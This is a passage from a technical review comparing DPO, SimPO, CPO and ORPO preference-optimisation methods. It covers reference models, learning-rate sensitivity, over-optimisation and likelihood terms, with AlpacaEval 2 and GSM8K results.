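DPO had the same loss even though it uses a reference model. In a separate test, with worked examples in the prompt, the starting model scored 68.7 on GSM8K, DPO 54.5 and SimPO 55.7. With Gemma-2-9B, however, SimPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1 to between 71.0 and 72.4 at three learning rates, with almost no change in mathematics scores. DPO scored 67.8 on AlpacaEval 2. How far a policy can move from its starting model without harm evidently depends on the model.

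A reference can determine whether a weaker model trains successfully. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B offline on the TL;DR data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which is known to suit DPO. Every SimPO run over-optimised, even with no margin, and larger margins made the over-optimisation worse. SimPO worked well at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷. The reference appears to widen the range of safe learning rates, so developers who remove it have to tune the rate more carefully. However, low rates cannot be the only protection against over-optimisation, because one of SimPO's successful Llama 3 configurations used a higher rate than DPO did.

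There is less evidence that SimPO outperforms DPO because the training responses were sampled from the model itself. In Meng and colleagues' main comparison, SimPO led DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.3 and 4.4 points in the Instruct settings, which used self-sampled responses, and by 6.4 and 3.8 points in the Base settings, which did not. The starting models also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of self-sampling, but it does show that SimPO can outperform DPO without it.

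CPO and ORPO include a likelihood term, which is another way to limit how far the policy moves. When Meng and colleagues added one to SimPO, the Llama-3-Instruct model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 53.7 to 41.4, while its GSM8K score rose from 55.7 to 64.1. When Zhao and colleagues added one to length-normalised DPO, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 4.4 points. The likelihood term probably explains much of why CPO and ORPO trail DPO on chat benchmarks even though they often keep more of the starting model's mathematical ability.
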